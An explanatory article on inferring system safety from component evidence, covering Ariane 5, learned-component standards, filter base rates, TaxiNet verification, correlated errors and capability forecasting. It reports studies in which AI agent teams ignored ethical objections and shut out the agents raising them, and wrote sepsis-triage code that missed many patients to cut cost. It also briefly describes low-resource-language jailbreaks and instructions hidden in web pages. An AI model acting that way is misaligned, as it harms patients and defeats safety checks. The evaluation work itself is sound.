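### How Ariane 5 outgrew its guidance unit

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence started. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference unit, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked.

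One routine in the software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let engineers resume an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software.

The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit processor load and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the velocity value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The value overflowed and the unit shut down, as its specification required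 after any such error.

The backup unit couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course and broke apart.

In contract terms, the unit's guarantee depended on horizontal velocity staying below a limit during those 40 seconds. The specification didn't state this limit, and the project partners had agreed to leave out Ariane 5's trajectory as well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that declaring the unit's operating limits would have revealed the mismatch.

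The supplier had rigorously tested the unit for environmental conditions, even beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers also simulated the complete flight many times. They had planned to connect the real units to these simulations and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 they decided to use software models instead, because they considered the real units fully qualified, doubted that the artificial signals would be precise enough, and could simulate equipment failures only with a model. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in treating the unit's separate qualification or its use on Ariane 4 as proof that it would work in the new rocket.

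Engineers left the real unit out of the simulations partly because they considered it already qualified, so the simulations could not reveal that its earlier results no longer applied. An assessor who counted the good record and the successful simulations as two independent confirmations would have underestimated the chance of missing the fault. If each had an independent 10% chance of missing it, both would miss it only 1% of the time. Because these simulations could never have found it, the chance would have stayed at 10%.

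After the Ariane 501 accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Inquiry Board found that including almost the whole unit in the earlier simulations would have been technically feasible. An evaluator reviewing a system test should therefore ask what replaced each reused component in the test, and whether the replacement had the same limits as the component itself.

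### Assumptions that nobody can list

Ariane 5 failed because of an assumption about the size of one number, which an engineer could have found by reading the code. A learned component, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians, has no line of code that specifies its limits. Its assessment relies on future inputs having roughly the same distribution as the test data, with the same kinds of images occurring in the same combinations and about as often. A supplier can specify the camera's height and the range of lighting, but not every coat, shadow or poster that might confuse the network.

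Suppose the network made errors on 1% of the test images, and 5% of the images in a new car are of a kind the test data lacked. If its error rate on the other 95% is still 1%, its overall error rate could be anywhere from just under 1% to almost 6%, depending on how many of the unfamiliar images it gets wrong. The integrator can't calculate this range without knowing what share of the images is unfamiliar.

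The older reuse procedures took shape when few components used machine learning. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey in which developers described 58 components that gave machines some autonomy, and only 12% of these used machine learning. Newer standards and methods deal with the missing specification by regulating the data.

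ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend its car safety standards to AI. Developers following it describe the range of inputs an AI component will face and derive safety requirements from the component's role in the vehicle. They treat each dataset as an engineered product with its own requirements, safety analysis and checks. After release, they monitor whether the safety argument still holds.

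AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, builds a safety argument in six stages, from the component's role in a particular system to its deployment. Developers must show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for that role, and must run the final tests on data not used in training. Because the argument starts from one system and its hazards, an integrator who moves the component to another product must at least redo the first stage, which may change the data requirements. For example, a pedestrian detector for city buses may need far more images of people standing close to the vehicle than one for motorway lorries.

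In guidance issued in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define an operational design domain for the learned part, covering both the ranges of operating conditions and their distribution. The system has to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have drafted a joint standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning.

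All these approaches give an integrator much more to examine than a single accuracy figure, but developers can write requirements only for conditions they have thought of. For example, the operational design domain of a landing aid that finds runways in camera images might specify altitude, distance, visibility and time of day, and a monitor could check all four. If an airport has unusual runway markings, the monitor may raise no alarm because all four conditions are within their specified limits. A statistical detector for unfamiliar images might flag the difference, but it also needs an assessment, which again depends on its test data.

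Changes to a neural network are also harder to analyse than changes to conventional software. An aircraft engineer can trace which functions call a revised piece of code and often retest only those. Retraining can alter every parameter of a network at once, and it can affect behaviour unrelated to the new training data, as it has in fine-tuned language models. Without evidence that a change has only local effects, the integrator should repeat all the tests.

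### What European suppliers must hand over

The integrator can check only the assumptions it knows about, so it depends on what the supplier discloses. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with their component suppliers, and the requirement binds both sides. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The two companies settle the details themselves, so a small integrator may struggle to get much from a large supplier. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, including this one, don't apply yet.

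Developers of general-purpose models have had more specific duties since August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, the format of inputs and outputs, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training and test data. The annex doesn't mention test results, so an integrator who wants error rates for each language will probably have to negotiate for them or measure them.

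Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duty to make a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, show how this can complicate an assessment. They attempted a trial certification of EmoPy, open-source software for recognising emotions in faces, as used in a project called RIOT. EmoPy no longer had an active development team. Some of the original developers answered questions, but the researchers had to rely on the existing documentation for everything else. They had chosen EmoPy partly because its documentation was thorough, so many abandoned components would probably be harder to assess.

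### A filter in a new product

A component can mislead an integrator even when the supplier's figures are correct and still apply. Suppose a supplier sells a classifier that flags chatbot requests that seem harmful. In the supplier's tests, it flagged 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones.

How far anyone can trust an alarm also depends on how common harmful requests are. If h is their share of all requests, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the proportion of alarms that are correct is

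hd / [hd + (1 − h)f]

In the original product, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. The integrator wants to use the classifier in a homework helper where only 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The table shows what would happen in a million requests to each product.

| | Original product | Homework helper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 990 | about 10 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 5,000 |
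| Proportion of alarms that are correct | about 17% | about 0.2% |

A person reviewing the alarms would find one harmful request in about every six alarms in the original product, but only one in every 500 in the homework helper. If the homework helper automatically blocks every flagged request, it inconveniences about as many innocent users as the original product would, but stops a hundredth as many harmful requests. The classifier and its accuracy on harmful and harmless requests haven't changed, but the supplier's assessment didn't cover whether an alarm is worth acting on in this product.

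The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.005%, to restore the original 17%. By the rule of three, the integrator would need 60,000 harmless requests with no false alarms to support that limit. The integrator could make the classifier less sensitive, but that would usually lower the detection rate too. The supplier should therefore provide the false-alarm and detection rates at several alarm thresholds.

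The calculation also assumes that the two rates carry over to the new product, which they may not. Suppose the supplier tested only English, and 30% of harmful requests in the new product are in a language where the classifier detects only 70% of them. Overall detection falls to 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 70%, or about 90%, so the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Safeguards have failed in this way before. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. They tested the model's own refusals rather than a separate classifier, but a classifier trained mainly on English could have the same weakness.

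A new task can cause similar problems. A classifier trained only on users' messages may miss a harmful instruction hidden in a web page that an agent reads. False alarms can also increase. For example, a filter tested on general conversation might block many of nurses' legitimate questions about lethal doses.

### What to ask for before accepting a learned component

The FAA requires developers of reusable software to summarise its functions, limitations, assumptions and open problems in a data sheet. An integrator of a learned component needs a longer list, and should count anything the supplier can't provide as work still to do:

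- The exact version assessed, including the model's parameters, the surrounding software and the alarm threshold. If the supplier runs the component on its own servers, the integrator also needs to know whether it can change without notice.
- The guaranteed behaviour, with error rates and numbers of test cases for each language, task or operating condition that matters.
- The origin and date of the test data, how the supplier selected and labelled them, and whether any of them also served for training or tuning.
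- The inputs the component expects, such as image resolution or message length, and the conditions the supplier left out of its tests.
- How common the event to be detected was in the test data and in earlier products, so that the integrator can recalculate the proportion of correct alarms.
- Known failures and unresolved problem reports, including those from other customers.
- What the component does with unfamiliar inputs, and whether it can signal them to the rest of the product.
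- The tests left for the integrator, with enough of the supplier's test cases and software to repeat the original results in the new product.
- What the supplier will do after a change or a newly discovered fault: how soon it will inform customers, which tests it will repeat and how long the old version will remain available.

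## Inferring the safety of a system from results on its parts

An approval covers the whole product, so an evaluator who has only assessments of the parts must show that the parts meet one another's assumptions and that their guarantees together support the safety claim for the whole. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes it as a way to split the verification of a large system into local checks of its components, with each check relying on assumptions about the rest of the system.

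### Brakes that depend on the battery

The shuttle's brake controller guarantees full pressure within 0.2 seconds if the supply voltage stays between 9 and 16 volts. Suppose it builds up that pressure with an electric pump that always uses 480 watts. (These figures are invented too.) The pump draws more current when the voltage is lower: 40 amps at 12 volts, 53 at 9 volts and 60 at 8 volts. The suppliers of the two parts give these guarantees:

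- The power supply stays between 9 and 16 volts as long as the brakes draw no more than 55 amps.
- The brakes draw no more than 55 amps as long as the voltage stays between 9 and 16 volts.

Each guarantee depends on the other, so the two alone don't prove that the voltage stays in its range. At 8 volts and 60 amps, neither supplier would have broken its guarantee, because neither assumption would hold. The engineers also need to know that the shuttle starts at 12 volts with the pump off, and that each part reacts with a short delay. Because of this delay, if one part has stayed within its limit until now, the other will stay within its own for at least another millisecond. The first millisecond is then safe because of how the shuttle started, the second is safe because the first was, and so on, so the voltage never leaves its range. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012)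 mentions several circular rules like this, and a simpler one in which only one part relies on the other.

The engineers can now work out the stopping distance. The vision unit guarantees a brake command within 0.3 seconds of a pedestrian becoming visible, and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds. If the tyres guarantee a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops from 50 km/h in the 26.2 metres calculated earlier, within the 30 metres available.

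The reasoning is valid, but the real shuttle needed 27.4 metres on average, so at least one of the guarantees must be false. Only a test of the whole shuttle would have revealed this.

### A vision network that steers an aircraft

Boeing has developed an experimental system for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

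Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied assume-guarantee reasoning to this system. They treated the controller and the aircraft's motion as one part, M₁, and the camera and network as the other, M₂. Their rule has two premises:

1. M₁ is safe whenever an assumption A about the network's estimates holds.
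2. M₂ always satisfies A.

If both premises are true, the whole system is safe. A computer can check the first premise exhaustively on a simplified model of M₁, and this check found no errors when the estimates were perfect. The team then computed the weakest sufficient assumption, which rules out no more estimates than necessary. For a coarse model of M₁ with 99 states, the assumption had only 7 states.

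This assumption is less strict than requiring accurate estimates. When the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are safe. Two of these are wrong but do no harm, because they make the controller turn left, just as the correct estimate does.

Păsăreanu and colleagues thought it infeasible to prove the second premise, because nobody can model every image the camera might record. They proposed checking the network's estimates against the assumption while the aircraft is moving. With this monitor, the modelled aircraft never broke either limit. But the chance that the network would violate the assumption at some point approached 100% on longer runs, even for the more accurate of two versions. A real aircraft with the monitor would eventually have to stop or hand over to a pilot.

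### Error rates in place of the network

The alternative is to accept that the network makes mistakes and calculate how often they endanger the aircraft. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and used the resulting error rates to replace the camera and network in a model of the whole system. The table gives the rates for heading.

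| Actual heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The published rates and steering rules are simple enough to work out two steps by hand. An aircraft that starts on the line and heads straight has a 26.6% chance of turning right unnecessarily, mostly because the network often mistakes straight for left. It is then to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, the chance that the estimates make it turn right again, past the 35-degree limit, is 3.7%. The probability of this error within two decisions is therefore

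0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 1.0%

A program called PRISM does this for every possible sequence of errors over longer runs. It calculates the probability that the modelled system will fail, which doesn't prove the system is safe but is more useful than the network's accuracy alone.

The calculation assumes that the test images are independent samples from the conditions of use and that those conditions do not change. The model also treats the error at each step as unrelated to earlier errors. But low sun that misleads the network in one image will probably still be there in the next. If a second wrong turn followed the first in a quarter of cases, the 1.0% would become 6.7%.

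The same problem affects a filter the team added to reject images the network was likely to get wrong. The filter accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, the system would give up about once in 30 million decisions, but in thick fog it could give up immediately.

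In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of images matters. They divided the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then modelled two consecutive 20-step periods. The aircraft had at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and heading straight.

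| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. An evaluator who saw only that figure would not know that lighting was the problem. Even the separate figures are accurate only if the dark images are typical of the darkness the aircraft will taxi in.

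The order of the periods matters too, because the second begins wherever the first left the aircraft. Watson and colleagues therefore combine periods only under a condition. If the aircraft starts each period in an acceptable range of positions, has an error probability of at most ε during the period, and otherwise ends it in the same range, the probability of an error over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

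With ε = 1% and 50 periods, the limit is about 39%. The acceptable range serves the same purpose as the voltage range in the shuttle.

The second example, a simulated race car, shows how one stretch of track can affect the next. On a track with a right turn, two straights and another right turn, the highest probability of an error was 6.0%. It rose to 51.4% when the last turn went left instead, although four left turns in a row gave only 33.8%.

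### Two checks that miss the same cases

Developers often put one safeguard behind another, such as a filter on a chatbot's replies behind a filter on users' requests. If each misses 1% of harmful cases, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 0.01% get past both. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor, the share of the first check's misses that the second check also misses, is 1% only if the two checks fail independently. If it is 10%, then 0.1% of harmful cases get through both checks, or 1,000 in a million instead of 100. A correlation of only 0.09 between the two checks' misses causes this tenfold increase.

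Two checks can miss the same requests more often than their separate miss rates suggest, even if the checks have nothing in common, because some requests may be harder than others. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are disguised, and each check misses a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each check then misses 1% of harmful requests overall. If the checks fail independently on the disguised requests, both miss 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of all harmful requests, while multiplying their overall miss rates would predict 0.01%.

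Software engineers learned from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 that separately written programs may not fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of the same missile-defence program from one specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

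An evaluator can measure the second factor by running the second check on the requests the first one missed. If the first misses 100 of 10,000 harmful requests and the second misses 10 of those 100, the second factor is about 10%, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 18%. Between 0.05% and 0.18% of harmful requests would then get past both checks. This interval ignores the smaller uncertainty about the first check's miss rate.

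### Mistakes that language models share

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, but different models often fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, all 37 would almost never miss the same question, even if each model missed half the test. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, although flaws in the test explain some of this agreement.

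Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote probably account for part of the shortfall. But on 1.6% of the questions, no model was correct. Two models as accurate as the best one would both have been wrong on only 0.9% if their errors were independent.

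An evaluator can't use the 87% as the second factor in the formula, because it measures how similar the models' answers are when they fail, not how often one model fails where another has.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A company that wants a second model to check the first should therefore look for one from a different developer and with a different base architecture. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models, so this precaution may help less as models improve.

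### Teams that behave differently from their members

Tests of a single agent may not predict how a team of copies of it will behave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared the two on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics or safety. In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote consulting proposals for situations where American regulators had taken action against real companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. A language model gave these scores, but people who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

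In the consulting teams, agents working on narrow tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and stopped emailing the agents that sent them. A single agent sees the whole problem and can't exclude its own objections from the discussion. Single agents also refused some requests outright, which accounted for about 22% of the difference in ethics scores.

The effect varies between models. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a hospital task, but was as large as before in a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no similar gap for two GPT models. This is weak evidence that GPT teams are safe, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team.

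*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the hospital and news tasks in more detail with five Claude models. In the hospital task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They are told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight programmers. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

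Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, where the safety score measured how little misinformation the program recommended, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An evaluator could not have predicted a model's result on one task from its result on the other.

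A lower safety score in these tasks is not simply a malfunction, because the team's program saves money, which was the other goal. But a hospital that had approved the single agent because it put patients first would be getting a system with quite different priorities.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer of the missed patients, and they were less likely to try to fix what they found. In the hospital task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That may be an overestimate, because the language model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run. The link was weaker in the news task.

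Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. In the hospital task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. An assessor should test the team with the roles and instructions it will have when deployed, because changing either can alter the result even if the model stays the same.

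People can also misuse several models in combination even when evaluators have judged each of them safe on its own.

### Accidents without a failed part

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later raised a broader objection to relying on results for parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the touchdown sensors registered a jolt from the lander's legs unfolding, and the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

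The sensors had responded to movement and the software had acted on their signals, both as designed, so more reliable sensors would not have saved the lander. Leveson therefore recommends first identifying the accidents to avoid, then asking how each command could contribute to one, for instance by coming too early, too late or not at all.

An advocate of assume-guarantee reasoning could reply that the lander's parts were mismatched, because the software relied on the sensors to signal only after touchdown and the sensors did not guarantee that. Writing down the assumption would have exposed the problem, as it would have with Ariane 5's guidance unit. But engineers who examine one part at a time may not think of such an assumption before a failure. Leveson's method gives them a better chance of finding it, and they can then check it like any other.

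Evidence about components is still useful because it reduces the number of situations that whole-system tests must cover. Suppose a vehicle has four parts, each with ten operating conditions. Testing every combination would take 10,000 tests. If engineers can show that only the brakes and the power supply affect each other, they need 100 tests for that pair and ten for each of the other two parts, or 120 in total. This reduction depends on showing that the other parts don't interact, for example because they share no power, data or physical space.

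For TaxiNet, the analysis that assumed perfect estimates found no fault in the simplified model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and the lighting results identified darkness as the main danger. An evaluator with a limited number of test runs could therefore do most of them on dark taxiways, and start some with the aircraft already turned to the right to see whether it recovers.

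## Predicting a new design from smaller or older ones

Before training a large language model, a developer can test only smaller versions and earlier models. Any forecast based on these is an extrapolation, but it can still be useful. If it suggests that the new model may be able to plan cyberattacks, the developer can prepare safeguards and the evaluator can find experts to test it, both of which take time.

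### From computation to training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that this probability was typically about e⁻², or 14%. The loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computation on training, and the fitted curve is called a scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

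L(C) = c/C^γ + h

Here C is the number of operations used in training, and h is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, since text is never completely predictable. A developer trains several small models, fits c, γ and h to their losses, and uses the fitted formula to predict the loss of a larger model. If γ is 0.15, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 29% of the loss above h.

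Another form separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

For the usual kind of language model, the training compute C is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama-2-7B, with seven billion parameters and two trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train.

These laws are well established, but an evaluator can't tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model can find flaws in software. That requires a second prediction, of task performance from the loss (or directly from the computation), which is much less reliable.

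### Two curves through the same results

Suppose a developer gives three small models the same 500 cybersecurity tasks, and they solve about 1%, 3% and 8% of them. (These figures are invented.) Each model used ten times as much computation as the one before. Let k be the number of tenfold increases since the smallest model. Two formulas fit the results:

Curve A: score = x/(1 + x), with x = 0.01 × 3^k

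Curve B: score = 0.4 × x/(1 + x), with x = 0.024 × 3.25^k

Curve A eventually approaches 100%. Curve B levels off at 40%, as it would if the other 60% of tasks required something that more computation doesn't provide.

| Computation relative to the smallest model | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested) | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 (tested) | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 100 (tested) | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 18% |
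| 10,000 | 45% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 71% | 36% |

With 500 tasks, a score of 8% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so the three results can't show which curve is right. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 40%. Curve A predicts that a model with 10,000 times the computation will need them, while curve B predicts that no model ever will. Even testing a fourth model, with 1,000 times the computation, would barely distinguish the curves.

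The uncertainty interval around a forecast usually assumes that the chosen formula is correct, so it leaves out the disagreement between formulas. An evaluator should ask for forecasts from several formulas that fit about equally well. If those forecasts fall on both sides of a threshold, the results from small models don't show whether the new design will cross it.

### How often task performance follows a curve

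Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the results of an earlier study that had trained models of different sizes and evaluated them on 46 tasks. In the best case, performance y depends on the loss x, measured on text kept out of training, through a simple formula:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, larger models sometimes did worse, or first improved and then declined. Some tasks showed no trend, some results were too noisy to reveal one, and on some tasks the models improved suddenly. The 39% may overstate how often performance can be forecast, because it counts how often a curve fitted existing results. As the cybersecurity example shows, such a curve can still fail to predict the next model's performance.

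Developers need a common held-out text to compare models trained on different data, but the choice of text can also reverse the conclusion. In one comparison, models were trained on one of two text collections, RedPajama or C4, and tested on CoQA, which involves answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4 text, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code.

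These forecasts also depend on details of the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used, and give three examples where the trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. Scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. An evaluator should therefore ask for a plot of the small models' results on the exact test in question. Lourie and colleagues add that better techniques might make such forecasts more reliable, as they did for training neural networks.

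*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also describes the record of such forecasts as mixed, but cites a more encouraging 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They found that models with the same training data and the same loss had similar capabilities, even when their size, architecture or way of splitting text into tokens differed. However, developers seldom keep their training data the same from one generation to the next.

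### Borrowing the trend from other model families

A single developer may have only three to five sizes of a model, which is too few to fit a reliable curve from computation to task scores. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues instead combined 77 openly available models from 21 families. A single curve fits such a mix poorly because families need different amounts of computation to reach the same ability. The team therefore assumed that a few underlying abilities determine the results on all tasks, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those abilities.

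To find the abilities, they looked for combinations of standard benchmark scores that explained most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained about 97%, and the first, roughly a general average, explained almost 80% alone. If S stands for a model's abilities and E for its error rate on a harder task, the two relations are

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

ln(E/(1 − E)) ≈ β × S + α

where θ and ν belong to the family, while α and β are the same for every family.

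The team fitted the second relation to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B and tested it on 30 larger ones. They used tasks, such as unscrambling words, on which earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly. With this many models, the apparent jump became a steep but smooth curve. Predictions from abilities had much lower squared errors than predictions from computation, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. For two arithmetic tasks, the team lowered the limit on computation because too many of the 47 models had nearly perfect scores, which would have made the forecast trivial.

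Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. They report that the predictions held. This is stronger evidence than a fit to old results, but the newer models were all base models, which developers train only to predict text. The check did not cover models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, later in September.

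The study also predicted how well models would work as agents, but there is less evidence for those predictions. The study held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

To forecast a model's results before it is trained, an evaluator needs θ and ν for its family, and for a new family nobody knows these values until the developer has trained a few small members. Without the values, the evaluator has to wait for the finished model, run the standard benchmarks on it and predict its results on the harder task from those scores. This can save an expensive test, but the system is no longer untested when the prediction is made.

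### Rating what each question demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents ADeLe, a method that predicts a model's success on individual questions. GPT-4o rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. Ratings range from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

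A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 has a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires only level 2, and the model answers 90.5% of that set correctly. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, taken from mathematical olympiads, require level 4 or 5 on several scales, and the model scores 13.3% on them. Both sets are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, so an evaluator who knew only the first score would badly overestimate the second.

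The researchers tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

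| Questions predicted | AUROC | Average error of the predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

The small errors in the last column show that the program can estimate a model's average score on a new benchmark fairly well, even though it often misjudges single questions. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and was measured on familiar tasks.

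An earlier version of the article, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports results for each model. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. If a model succeeds on many questions even at the highest difficulty level, its results contain too few failures to show what is difficult for it. The predictions may therefore be weakest for the most capable models, which are usually the ones evaluators care about.

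In all these tests, each program learned from the answers of the model it predicted, and only the questions were new. A new model therefore has to answer a large set of rated questions before its results can be predicted. ADeLe can then reduce the number of further tests, but its scales don't yet cover propensities such as deception, and few of its questions resemble work as an agent.

### Rare behaviour in a larger number of queries

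Developers also need to extrapolate when a finished model is about to receive far more queries than they could test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with extreme-value statistics, which is also used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

A model's replies to the same query vary, so even a query it nearly always refuses may have a small chance p of producing a harmful reply. The researchers estimate p for every query in a sample and convert it to a score:

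ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. For the riskiest queries, theory suggests that the share S of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Among n queries, about one should exceed the score at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for the riskiest query is

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

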